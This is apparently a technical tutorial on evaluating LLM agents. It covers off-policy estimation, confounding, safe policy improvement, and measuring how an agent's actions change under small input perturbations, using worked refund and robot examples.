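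The loss compounds when an episode has several decisions. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, write the weight of a whole episode as the product of the weights at each step. The environment's probabilities cancel because they are the same for both policies. With ten decisions like the one above, the effective sample is 0.36¹⁰ of the data, or about one episode in 27,000, so a million logged episodes would give an effective sample of about 37. Episodes with ten approvals make up 35% of the log and have a weight of 0.003 each. Episodes with ten escalations have a weight of nearly ten million each but occur once in ten billion episodes. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, describe the exponential growth of variance with episode length as a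 well-known weakness of the method.

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records often makes the estimate more accurate. If the log happened to contain 110 escalations and 890 approvals, with the same share upheld, the plain estimate would be 0.671 and the self-normalised estimate would be 0.642, which is closer to the true value of 0.65.

Reweighting cannot help with actions that the baseline never took. The retailer's original rules always treated the same form in the same way. If they always approved a certain kind of request at once and the agent would ask for a photograph, the log does not show what those customers would have sent. Regret can arise only where the two policies act differently, and in those cases the log has no outcomes for the agent's action. A retailer that expects to replace a fixed system should therefore add some randomness to it well in advance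 and record the probability of each action.

### Adding a predictor and a confidence bound

A doubly robust estimate combines the weights with a model that predicts the return of each action. It starts with the average return that the model predicts for the agent's actions, then adds a correction from the log:

estimate = average predicted return + average of w × (actual return − predicted return).

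Suppose the model predicts a return of 0.7 for an approval and 0.5 for an escalation, and the predicted return for the agent is 0.60. The logged approvals had an average return of 0.8, so the model's prediction for them was too low by 0.1 on average. These approvals make up 90% of the records, and each has weight 0.56. The correction is therefore 0.9 × 0.56 × 0.1 = 0.05, which raises the estimate to 0.65.

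The name means that either part can make up for errors in the other. The correction removes the model's error on average if the weights are right. If the model is right, the differences between actual and predicted returns average zero, so wrong weights add no bias. The estimate is usually also more precise, because the large weights multiply prediction errors instead of whole returns. In this example, the standard error falls from 0.021 to 0.007.

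A cautious operator would release an agent only if a lower confidence bound on its return were above the baseline's return. For the plain estimate of 0.65, Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that the weighted returns have a known range, gives a 95% lower bound of 0.55. Treating the estimate as normally distributed gives 0.62. Simão and colleagues note that methods based on such inequalities tend to be conservative, that the normal assumption is false when there are few episodes, and that one bootstrap method, which resamples the log, tends to be too optimistic. With ten decisions per episode, Hoeffding's bound is useless because its margin is proportional to the largest possible weighted return.

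### Free text and unknown probabilities

A language-model agent's action may be a whole message. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments that the model produces one at a time. If the new agent gives each token of a logged 200-token reply a probability 10% lower than the old agent did, the reply's weight is 0.9²⁰⁰, less than one in a billion. When Liu and colleagues compared pairs of agents on four benchmarks, the weights of whole episodes spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

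Weights like these can make a doubly robust estimate fail without any obvious sign. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, prove that when nearly all the weights in a sample are close to zero, the correction almost vanishes and the prediction model's error remains. The occasional enormous weight then changes the estimate drastically. A simple check is whether the weights average about 1. A much lower average means that the log contains almost none of the agent's typical behaviour.

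Xiang and colleagues convert each prompt and response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, instead of using token probabilities. They then give more weight to human-rated responses from the old model that resemble the new model's responses. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, they estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4's answer to a competitor's. The average error was 0.414 with importance weighting, 0.088 with a doubly robust estimate and 0.049 with their method. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the errors were 0.272, 0.065 and 0.010.

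An error of 0.049 is still too large to detect a regret of two or three points. The method also assumes that the prediction model makes similar errors on responses with similar meanings, which is doubtful for refunds because "We can refund this" and "We can't refund this" are nearly the same sentence. The method covers only single responses, and Xiang and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

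An evaluator can often avoid the problem by treating only the consequential choice as the action, such as whether to approve, deny or escalate. Ozolcer and Bae (2025) did this for a coach that answered questions about users' wearable data, in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*. They reduced each turn to two choices: which tool to use, if any, and whether to answer concisely or in detail. Seven students used the coach and rated 280 of its 350 turns.

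The log did not contain the probabilities of these choices, so Ozolcer and Bae trained classifiers to reconstruct them. For the choice of tool, the reconstructed probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.157 on average. Errors of that size matter when the probability is small. If an action's true probability is 0.26 and the classifier estimates 0.10, the weight for an agent that always takes that action is 10 instead of 3.8.

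A policy that always uses a tool earned 0.304 on a combined score that weighted user ratings and tool success differently for people with low and high health literacy. A policy that never uses a tool earned 0.044. On an unweighted score for tool success and engagement, the always-tool policy earned 0.229 and the no-tool policy earned 0.328. The always-tool policy's regret against the no-tool policy was therefore −0.26 on the combined score and +0.10 on the unweighted score.

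Averaging also obscured differences between users. Always using a tool raised estimated satisfaction by 0.525 standard deviations for people with high health literacy and low confidence in their own abilities, but lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.436 standard deviations for people with low literacy and high confidence. However, the study had only seven people in four groups, so at least one group had no more than one member. Ozolcer and Bae also evaluated each turn separately and do not claim to estimate the value of whole conversations. The study demonstrates the method well, but it provides very weak evidence about which policy is better.

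### Simulating or replaying the environment

Another approach is to use the log to build a simulator, often called a world model, and run the new agent inside it. Liu and colleagues train a diffusion model, which generates a compressed version of the next observation by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The agent uses this compressed observation to pick an action, and the simulator then generates the next one. A separate component predicts the rewards.

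Liu and colleagues tested the simulator on question answering, simulated science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. They made five versions of each new agent, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions replaced by random ones, and ran every version in the real benchmark to check the simulator's rankings. The simulator's rank correlation averaged 0.82 over six comparisons, ranging from 0.67 to 0.90, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship. Plain importance weighting averaged −0.61 and the doubly robust estimate −0.15, even though both were given the old agent's actual token probabilities. Self-normalised weighting averaged 0.48, but Liu and colleagues attribute its high scores on some tasks to ties between numbers too small for the computer to represent.

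This method is promising, but it does not yet measure regret. Telling an agent from a half-random version of itself is much easier than telling two competent agents apart. Five of the six comparisons had only five points, and the 95% interval for the lowest correlation runs from −0.91 to +1.00. A correct ranking also doesn't give the size of the difference, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether the simulated returns were accurate in absolute terms. The method also feeds simulated observations directly into the agent's internal representation of text, so it does not suit a model available only through a company's interface.

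When the environment is software, an evaluator may be able to restore a logged state and try a different action from there. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), a study of replay for language agents, points out that the restored copy must match the original exactly, including hidden details such as a tool's internal counters and the search index it was using. If the evaluator replays only some decisions, the log must also record each decision's probability of being selected for replay.

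Even a faithful replay can give unstable results. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) restored states from tool-using agents' runs, forced each permitted intervention in turn and let the agent continue. Across three rounds, the best intervention changed at 345 of 725 points (48%), even at temperature 0. Each round ran every intervention only once, too few times to tell which was better.

### Hidden confounders

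All the weighting methods so far assume that the log contains everything that influenced both the action and its outcome. A hidden confounder is something that influenced both but is missing from the log.

Suppose human staff used to decide refunds and could see customers' photographs, which the retailer did not keep. Of 1,000 requests that look identical in the log, 500 came with a convincing photograph and 500 with a doubtful one. Staff approved 90% of the convincing cases and 10% of the doubtful ones. Auditors uphold every approval of a convincing case and 20% of approvals of doubtful ones. The log therefore shows 500 approvals, of which auditors upheld 450 + 10 = 460.

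Suppose an agent cannot see photographs and approves everything. In the log, staff seem to approve with probability 0.5, so each approval has weight 2 and the agent's estimated return is 2 × 460/1,000 = 0.92. Its real return would be (500 + 100)/1,000 = 0.60. More records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

One remedy is a small randomised experiment. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study users who choose their own language model and then rate its output. People who like short summaries may pick a model known for them and also rate short summaries more highly. Jin and Syrgkanis show that each model's value can be recovered by combining an experiment that assigns models at random with a replay of every model on saved inputs. The replay produces the outputs, and the experiment provides unbiased scores for them.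 The log of users' own choices isn't needed to recover these values, but it can make the estimate more precise.

The test used 20 models' summaries of 48 news articles, with simulated logs and experiments. Regret here is the shortfall from the best model for each article. With 2,000 logged ratings and 20 randomised ones, regret was 0.0170 using the experiment alone and 0.0128 using the best method that drew on the log. With 200 randomised ratings, the figures were 0.0121 and 0.0128, so the log no longer helped. The proof covers only single responses, because in a longer conversation a user's hidden circumstances also affect what they write next.

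When an experiment is impossible, an evaluator can ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a parameter Λ that limits how far hidden information could have raised or lowered the odds of an action. If Λ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the refund example, the odds of approval in the log are 1 to 1, but the real odds were 9 to 1 for convincing photographs and 1 to 9 for doubtful ones, so Λ is 9. The agent's worst-case return is 0.92 if Λ is 1, 0.88 if it is 2 and 0.60 if it is 9. The true return is also 0.60, so a retailer that had guessed a Λ of 2 would have set its worst case 0.28 too high.

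Λ cannot be estimated from the data. Jin and colleagues suggest leaving out each recorded variable in turn, seeing how much the estimated odds change, and assuming that a hidden variable might matter about as much. The choice of Λ can change the decision. In data on Head Start, an American preschool programme, a method that ignored hidden confounding recommended enrolling no children, while Jin and colleagues' method gave priority to children from families with lower incomes and less-educated mothers.

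### Robust baseline regret

A log usually leaves several models of the environment plausible. Petrik and colleagues show that a test that requires the agent's lowest return across these models to exceed the baseline's highest can reject an agent that outperforms the baseline in every one of them.

In their example, the effects of actions are known in one state and very uncertain in the next. The agent makes a better choice than the baseline in the known state, and then both take the same action in the uncertain one.

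| Plausible model | Agent's return | Baseline's return | Agent minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain state turns out badly | −9 | −10 | +1 |
| Uncertain state turns out well | +11 | +10 | +1 |

Comparing both policies within each model removes the uncertainty they share, much as paired runs remove the effect of task difficulty. If we bound each policy separately, we reject the agent because its worst case is −9 and the baseline's best case is +10, although these figures come from different models and only one model can be true. The baseline would fail the same test against itself, since its worst case is −10 and its best case is +10.

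Petrik and colleagues therefore look for the policy that solves

max over π of min over ξ of [ J(π, ξ) − J(baseline, ξ) ],

where ξ ranges over the plausible models. The expression in brackets is the agent's regret with the sign reversed, so this policy has the lowest worst-case regret. The result is never below zero, because the baseline itself is one of the candidates. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the chosen policy is certain to do at least as well as the baseline.

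The best policy may have to act at random. In another of their examples there are two plausible models and two candidate actions.

| | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 | Smallest gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Action A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Action B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A or B, each with probability 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Neither action guarantees an improvement, because each gains nothing in one of the models. Tossing a coin between them gains 0.5 on average in both models, but it increases rerun noise.

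Finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP. Even finding the worst model for a single given agent is NP-hard, because the same model must make the agent do badly and the baseline do well. The worst assumption about one state therefore depends on how both policies use the other states. An evaluator with a short list of candidate simulators can avoid this problem by running both policies in each simulator and reporting the highest regret.

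For larger problems, Petrik and colleagues propose an approximation that treats the effects of the baseline's own actions as known exactly. The baseline's return is then a fixed number, which leaves a standard problem solvable in polynomial time. The assumption is reasonable when the log comes from the baseline, because its usual actions will appear many times, but it is weaker for situations the baseline rarely encountered. In a simulation of customers using a website, the approximation reliably improved on the baseline. When data were scarce, a policy optimised for the single most likely model could be much worse than the baseline.

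### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB, uses a simpler rule to build a new policy from the log. It counts how often each action appears in each state. If a count is below a set threshold, the new policy takes that action in that state with the same probability as the baseline. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

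Suppose the old system approved 700 of 1,000 similar requests, denied 200 and escalated 100, and the threshold is 150. Escalation falls below the threshold, so the new policy keeps its old probability of 0.1. If approval looks better than denial, approval gets the other 0.9. The rule keeps the policy from favoring an action that looked good in only a handful of cases, but also from abandoning a rare action that may be bad. It copies the baseline's probabilities while the policy is being built, though operators can also fall back to the baseline in live use.

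The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return is no more than ζ below the baseline's. Simão and colleagues give a bound on this allowed loss:

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · ln(2·|X|·|A|·2^|X| / δ) ) − estimated improvement.

N is the threshold, |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and V_max is the largest possible value. With 20 states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.9, returns between −1 and 1, and 95% confidence, the first term is 8.3 at a threshold of 1,000, which is several times the range of possible returns. At a threshold of a million, it is still 0.26. In practice, researchers choose a much lower threshold than a useful guarantee would require and rely on tests to show that the method works.

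SPIBB requires the baseline's probabilities, but there may be no record of them if the baseline was a group of people. Simão and colleagues prove that estimating them from the frequencies in the log preserves the guarantee, with a slightly larger allowed loss and slightly less confidence. In the example above, estimating them from 10,000 logged episodes would add about 0.2 to the allowed loss.

Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, combine records from situations known to follow the same probabilities. On a slippery grid, for example, every move may have the same chance of a slip, so data from one move helps estimate that chance for all of them. They also remove actions that cannot be best whatever the probabilities are. On some benchmarks these techniques reduced the data needed by a factor of about 100. But the worst runs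 sometimes lost more than ordinary SPIBB did, because one wrong estimate now affected many states. Raising the threshold reduced these losses.

Copying the baseline is safe only if the baseline is safe. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a "shield" that restricts the actions of both the baseline and the new policy. The method uses the log to estimate a range for the probability of each outcome. The shield then forbids any action that, in the worst case within those ranges, leaves too high a chance of entering an unsafe state or missing the goal. This requires a list of the unsafe states and knowledge of which outcomes are possible.

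In 1,000 runs of each method on four benchmarks, the shield generally improved both the average and the worst results when data were scarce. In a Pac-Man maze with 118,000 states, the average of the worst ten runs with the shield was higher than the average of all runs without it. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies learned from small logs avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The guarantee of improvement is relative to the shielded baseline, so the new policy can still have positive regret against the original baseline if the shield blocks a profitable action.

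SPIBB and both refinements count how often a state recurs, but a customer's message almost never recurs word for word. To use them, the retailer would first have to sort requests into kinds, and poor sorting would make the counts misleading. If gift returns with and without an order number were sorted into the same kind, a thousand easy cases with a number would make approval look well tested for the hard cases without one.

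## Making small input changes and measuring how the actions change

An evaluator can measure action stability without a baseline policy or a reward. The evaluator makes small changes to clean inputs that should not alter the right action, then compares the agent's actions before and after. The comparison will be misleading if some of the changes did alter the right action, or if the evaluator mistakes ordinary variation between runs on the same input for a response to the change.

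### Adding noise to sensor readings

For a numeric input, the perturbation set is usually a range around the true value:

B(s) = { s′ : |s′ᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every sensor i },

where sᵢ is the true value at sensor i and εᵢ is the largest error that sensor normally makes. Suppose a warehouse robot measures its distance from a shelf to within 2 cm and its speed to within 0.05 m/s. If it is 1.50 m away and moving at 0.80 m/s, the set contains all distance readings from 1.48 to 1.52 m, combined with all speed readings from 0.75 to 0.85 m/s.

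The evaluator should take each bound from calibration records or the manufacturer's specification. A single bound of 0.05 for both sensors would allow distance errors of 5 cm, which this robot would not normally encounter. Control software often rescales readings before passing them to a neural network, and the evaluator should then rescale the bounds in the same way. If the software divides distances by 10 m, an error of 2 cm becomes 0.002.

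Errors also follow patterns over time. If each of ten readings has its own random error of up to 2 cm, the errors partly cancel and typically shift the average by less than half a centimetre. A badly mounted sensor may shift every reading, and therefore the average, by 2 cm. The evaluator should test both patterns. If the software calculates speed from successive distances, the evaluator should change only the distances and let the software recalculate the speed, because changing the two separately could produce combinations that the robot would never receive.

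Random draws from the set show how the agent typically responds to errors of this size, but they will probably miss the most harmful error. Finding that error takes a deliberate search.

### Rewording requests and rearranging data

For a language-model agent, harmless changes can occur in the customer's message, the records the agent looks up and its tool descriptions.

| Part of the input | Clean | Perturbed |
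|---|---|---|
| Message | "My blender came on Tuesday with a cracked jug." | "Cracked jug on the blender I got Tuesday" |
| Order record | Delivery date, then price in dollars | Price in cents, then delivery date |
| Tool | issue_refund(order_id, amount) | issue_refund(order_ref, refund_value) |

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) reorders the conditions in a request, changes date formats and adds irrelevant details. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models that analyse spreadsheets. It shuffles rows and columns, renames headers, converts units along with their labels, and splits one table into several linked ones.

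An evaluator who renames a tool's parameters must also update the tool's description and the code behind it, or the call will fail whatever the agent does. The evaluator must then translate the new names back before comparing actions. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a study of when models use tools, treats two calls as the same if the function, argument names and values match, ignoring differences such as 10 and 10.0. The retailer could also ignore the wording of a free-text "reason" argument, but not a change in the amount.

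Crude text matching can make a stable agent look unstable. If the test software searches each reply for the word "approve", it will record a changed action when the agent writes "refund granted". *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and traced much of their apparent sensitivity to scoring methods, including rigid matching of this kind. The variation fell substantially when a language model judged the answers instead.

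Language models can write paraphrases easily, but these may be tidier than what customers write. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Brittlebench* that such paraphrases might even make questions easier by standardising the language. Artificial typos can make text messier than what customers write. For example, the default setting in *Brittlebench* gives each word a 50% chance of a typo. The retailer's own logs are a better guide to how customers write.

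Input changes should be made at the point where they would enter the system in live use. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), separate software matched each request to a step in a task and told the agent whether that step was already done. Some rewordings caused errors in this software, so the agent skipped steps it still had to do. The same model interpreted the rewording correctly when given the raw transcript, so testing the model alone would have missed the problem.

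### Checking that the right action is unchanged

Romanou and colleagues accept a change if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. Three experts checked samples of the riskiest changes, such as typos and deleted words, and a language model checked 2,400 examples and found only five failures. In these, the change damaged a critical phrase, for example by splitting "greater than" or deleting "of" from a statement about quantities. Changes to refund requests also need care around words such as "not", "before" and "within".

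Shi and colleagues check each changed file in three stages. Software first confirms that only the intended parts have changed. A language model then answers the question from the new file without knowing what the change was, and its answer must match the original answer. Finally, human experts review the example. About 86% of the candidates passed all three stages.

The retailer could have staff decide perturbed requests in the same way, without seeing the originals. Staff sometimes disagree about identical requests, so some of the originals should go to two people each. If pairs of staff disagree on 10% of identical requests, a similar rate of disagreement between decisions on the originals and on their perturbed versions is no evidence that the rewording changed the meaning.

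Gupta treats two requests as equivalent if they should lead to the same end state, such as the same confirmed booking. Software can then check automatically whether the agent succeeded, but the rewording may still be unfair. For example, "tomorrow" is equivalent to a calendar date only if the agent knows today's date.

Even a few faulty input changes, meaning ones that alter the right action, can distort the results. Suppose an agent changes its action on 4% of harmless input changes and 90% of faulty ones. If 5% of the perturbation set is faulty, the measured rate will be 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 90% = 8.3%, and more than half of the recorded instability will be sensible behaviour.

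A small audit cannot rule out that input changes sometimes alter a request's intent. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) used a language model to check 50 requests with typos and found no shifts in intent, but the true rate could still be as high as 6%. The audit scored each pair of original and changed requests from 1 to 5 and reported only scores of 1 and 2 as failures. A test of action stability should also exclude changes that scored 3, which meant that a parameter or constraint had become ambiguous.

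### Missing and false information

Deleting the delivery date from an order record is a small edit, but it may change the right action from approving to escalating. If the perturbation set included this edit, an agent that noticed the missing date and escalated would count as unstable, while one that guessed the date and still approved would count as stable.

Shi and colleagues run two separate tests. One changes the form of the data but keeps the evidence, so the answer should stay the same. The other deletes necessary evidence or adds contradictory values, so the model should refuse or ask for clarification. A model that points out the problem but still guesses gets half credit. Different models did best on the two tests, which a combined score would have hidden.

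Tool failures also need their own test. If the order database times out, the agent should probably try again, and that extra call is not instability. False information that looks normal is harder to deal with. If the database gives the wrong delivery date and nothing contradicts it, even a sound agent will make the wrong decision, so this case tests the retailer's safeguards against bad data.

### Changes that should alter the action

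An agent that denies every request will pass any test that contains only harmless changes. The evaluator therefore needs a control set of small changes that should alter the action. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* includes requests that could refer to either of two steps, where the agent should ask which step the user means instead of acting.

Control changes should look like harmless ones, so that responding correctly depends on what the change means. For example, changing "arrived on the 3rd" to "arrived on the 30th" belongs in the control set if it brings the customer inside the refund window. Changing it to "arrived on the 4th" is harmless if the customer is still outside the window. The agent succeeds on a control change only if it switches to the right action. Switching from denying the request to escalating it is a response to the change, but not the one the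 refund terms require.

Suppose two agents give these results:

| Agent | Action changed on harmless edits | Switched to the right action on control edits |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | 35% |
| Second | 6% | 94% |

The first agent looks better if the evaluator tests only harmless edits. But it also ignores most of the edits that matter, so its stability comes largely from not reading the request closely.

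### Comparing discrete actions

The flip rate is the number of changed actions divided by the number of comparisons. The retailer's agent changed 120 of 1,000 decisions when the retailer reworded the requests, so its flip rate was 12%.

This figure does not show whether the changes were for better or worse. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, a study of models whose users push back on an answer, Huang and Zhang (2026) point out that a single flip rate counts corrections and capitulations alike. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) separately reports the share of right answers that became wrong and the share of wrong answers that became right. The retailer's agent originally got 850 decisions right and 90 wrong, and it escalated the other 60 requests. After the rewording, 60 of the 850 right decisions became wrong (7%), and 60 of the 90 wrong ones became right (67%). The rewording seems to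 have disproportionately affected requests that the agent was already handling badly.

Another common measure is the share of requests for which at least one rewording changes the action. This share rises with the number of rewordings tried. If each rewording independently has a 10% chance of changing the action, the share is 10% with one rewording and 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% with five.

Flip rates also depend on how many test cases are borderline. Huang and Zhang found effects several times larger near a model's decision boundary. Some of these flips are unavoidable. If a robot must stop within 1.50 m of a shelf and its sensor is accurate to 2 cm, any policy that relies on one reading will sometimes flip at a true distance of 1.49 m. The evaluator should report borderline cases separately.

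Total variation distance compares the probabilities of all the actions. For distributions p and q, it is

TV = ½ Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|.

If an agent approves a request with probability 0.95 under one wording and 0.55 under another, and otherwise denies it, the total variation distance between the two action distributions is ½(0.40 + 0.40) = 0.40. A flip rate based on the most likely action would be zero, because that action is "approve" under both wordings.

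Total variation treats a change from 0.45 to 0.55 the same as a change from 0 to 0.10. The second may matter more if the action is one that the agent should never take. Jensen-Shannon distance gives it more weight:

JS = √( H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q) ), with m = (p + q)/2.

H is entropy, −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), which measures how uncertain the action is. With two possible actions, the distance is 0.09 when the probability of one action changes from 0.45 to 0.55, and 0.23 when it changes from 0 to 0.10. Some studies report the quantity under the square root, called Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0.007 and 0.052 for the same two changes. An evaluator who compares published figures needs to know which version each study used.

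Neither distance accounts for how harmful an error is. Moving 10% of decisions from approval to escalation gives the same distance as moving them to denial. Both distances also tend to be too high when estimated from a few runs. If an agent approves both wordings with probability 0.5, the true distance is zero, but ten runs of each will give an estimated total variation of 0.18 on average.

### Comparing continuous actions

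A steering angle or braking force rarely repeats exactly, so nearly every comparison would count as a flip. The evaluator can instead average the action over several runs at each perturbed input and see how much the averages vary. If μⱼ is the mean action at input j, and μ̄ is the average over all J inputs, the covariance of the mean actions is

C = (1/J) Σⱼ (μⱼ − μ̄)(μⱼ − μ̄)ᵀ.

Suppose four slightly different readings lead a robot to steer by 1°, 1°, 3° and 3° on average, and to brake at 10%, 10%, 30% and 30% of full force. The variance is 1 for steering and 100 for braking, and the covariance between them is 10. The positive covariance means the robot brakes harder on the same readings that make it steer further. Braking has the larger variance only because of its units, so the evaluator should divide each component by its normal range before adding the variances.

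Averages can hide dangerous changes. If the robot goes straight on one reading and swerves 10° left or right with equal probability on another, its mean steering angle is zero in both cases. The evaluator should therefore also compare the spread of the actions, or plot them.

Covariance ignores the size of the input change. The change in action per unit of input change includes it:

‖μ(o′) − μ(o)‖ / ‖o′ − o‖.

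If a distance reading falls by 2 cm and the robot brakes 0.1 m/s² harder, the ratio of action change to input change is 5 m/s² per metre. The evaluator should use mean actions over reruns here too, because the noise between reruns does not shrink with the input change and would inflate the ratio for tiny changes.

The ratio works well for smooth controllers but badly for those that switch suddenly. Suppose a robot brakes at 6 m/s² when the reading is below 1.50 m and doesn't brake otherwise. The ratio is zero for most small changes, but when a change crosses the threshold, the ratio is 600 if the change is 1 cm and 6,000 if it is 1 mm. The robot's braking changes by the same amount in both cases, so the evaluator should also report the largest change in action. A high ratio can also be appropriate, since a robot close to a shelf should react strongly to small changes in distance. Calculating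 the baseline's ratio on the same readings helps show whether the agent's reaction is excessive.

### Comparing action sequences

Agents often take several actions per task, so their runs can be compared by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence of actions into another. Rabanser and colleagues divide this by the length of the longer sequence, which gives a value from 0 to 1. They also use Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare how often each type of action occurs. They apply both measures to reruns of the same task, but the measures work equally well for reworded tasks.

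Suppose the refund agent's clean sequence is: verify the customer, look up the order, read the terms, refund.

| Perturbed sequence | Edit distance | Change in action frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Look up, verify, read terms, refund | 2/4 = 0.50 | None |
| Verify, look up, read terms, deny | 1/4 = 0.25 | Some |
| Verify, look up, read terms, refund ten times the amount | 0 | None |

The first change may be harmless, but it has the largest edit distance. The last change is the most expensive, but it scores zero on both measures because they compare only action names. The evaluator should therefore check the final decision and its important arguments separately.

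Differences can also build up over an episode. If a change in wording leads an agent to ask for a photograph, the agent then receives different information, and its later actions should differ too. To measure the reaction to the wording alone, an evaluator can freeze the conversation just before a decision, change the wording and compare only the next action. Running whole episodes instead shows how much the first difference affects later actions.

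### Separating the effect of wording from rerun noise

All these measures can pick up rerun noise, which even the newest models show. In Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, a model gets credit for an easy question only if it answers correctly on every repeat. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model did this on just over 92% of question families. When one correct answer was enough, the top twelve models all scored at least 99.3%.

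Suppose two agents each see four wordings of the same refund request and approve it with these probabilities:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Agent B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Agent A is brittle because the fourth wording reverses its usual decision. Agent B is erratic, but the wording makes no difference to it.

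If we count an approval as 1 and any other action as 0, both agents' actions have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The law of total variance splits this into two parts:

Var(a) = E_w[ Var(a | w) ] + Var_w( E[a | w] ).

The first part is rerun noise, the average variance when the wording w stays fixed. For agent A, it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 at every wording. The second part is the variance of the approval probabilities across wordings, which is (3 × 0.2² + 0.6²)/4 = 0.12 for agent A. For agent B, the whole 0.21 is rerun noise.

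An evaluator who runs each wording once and compares the first with the other three will get the opposite impression, that the brittle agent A is slightly steadier than agent B. Two independent runs with approval probabilities p and q disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). For agent A, this is 0.18 for the second and third wordings and 0.82 for the fourth, an average of 0.39. For agent B, it is always 0.42.

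| | Rerun noise (variance) | Wording effect (variance) | Flip rate | Rerun disagreement | Flip rate minus rerun disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Agent B | 0.21 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 |

Subtracting the rate at which two runs of the same wording disagree puts the agents in the right order. The evaluator has to rerun the perturbed wordings as well as the clean one, because

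p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[ 2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q) ] + (p − q)².

Half the term in square brackets is the average rerun disagreement of the two wordings, and (p − q)² is the effect of the wording. Suppose an agent approves with probability 0.5 under the clean wording and 0.9 under the perturbed one. The flip rate and the clean wording's rerun disagreement are both 0.50, so subtracting one from the other would leave zero and hide a difference of 40 percentage points. Subtracting the average for both wordings, 0.34, leaves 0.16, which is the correct value of (p − q)².

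The adjusted flip rate still depends on which wording the evaluator calls clean. If agent A's fourth wording were the clean one, the adjusted rate would be 0.64 instead of 0.21. The wording variance would be 0.12 either way, so it is a better summary when no wording is more natural than the others.

For more than two actions, the evaluator can take each action in turn, code it as 1 if the agent chose it and 0 otherwise, and add up the variances. The law also holds for continuous actions, where the wording effect becomes the covariance of the mean actions.

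### Measuring many requests

An agent's actions also vary across requests because different customers deserve different decisions. Romanou and colleagues apply a three-part version of the law to whether answers are correct. For refunds, the parts are variation between requests, between wordings of the same request, and between runs of the same wording. An evaluator can apply this version to the actions themselves, which also detects a change from one wrong action to another.

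Romanou and colleagues ran each wording once, so they could not separate the second and third parts. They therefore describe their figure for wording as an upper bound. This bound can be very loose. With one run per wording, all of agent B's variance would count as a wording effect.

Wording's share of the total variance can also mislead, because the total depends on the test set. Wording accounts for 0.12 of agent A's total variance of 0.21, or 57%. Suppose the test also includes an equal number of requests that agent A approves with probability 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 or 0.9, depending on the wording. The wording variance is still 0.12, but the total rises to 0.25 and the share falls to 48%. The agent is just as sensitive to wording on the new requests, so the evaluator should report the wording variance as well as its share.

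The relative effects of wording and rerun noise can differ even between two measures of the same kind of output. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of models' ideas, and rerun noise explained 11%. For the number of ideas, prompts explained 4% and rerun noise 34%. Not all of those prompts were harmless rewordings, but the difference shows why an estimate of rerun noise for one measure cannot be used for another.

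*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also allows for interactions, such as a wording that affects only some requests. To detect these, the retailer could apply the same set of changes to every request. For example, removing all punctuation might make no difference on average but have a large effect on messages that list several items.

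### Correcting for a small number of runs

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the approval probabilities, and errors in these estimates look like wording effects. With J wordings and K runs of each, let p̂ⱼ be the observed approval rate for wording j and p̄ the average of these rates. An unbiased estimate of rerun noise is

Ŵ = (1/J) Σⱼ [K/(K − 1)] p̂ⱼ(1 − p̂ⱼ),

and the corrected wording variance is

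V̂ = (1/J) Σⱼ (p̂ⱼ − p̄)² − [(J − 1)/J] · Ŵ/K.

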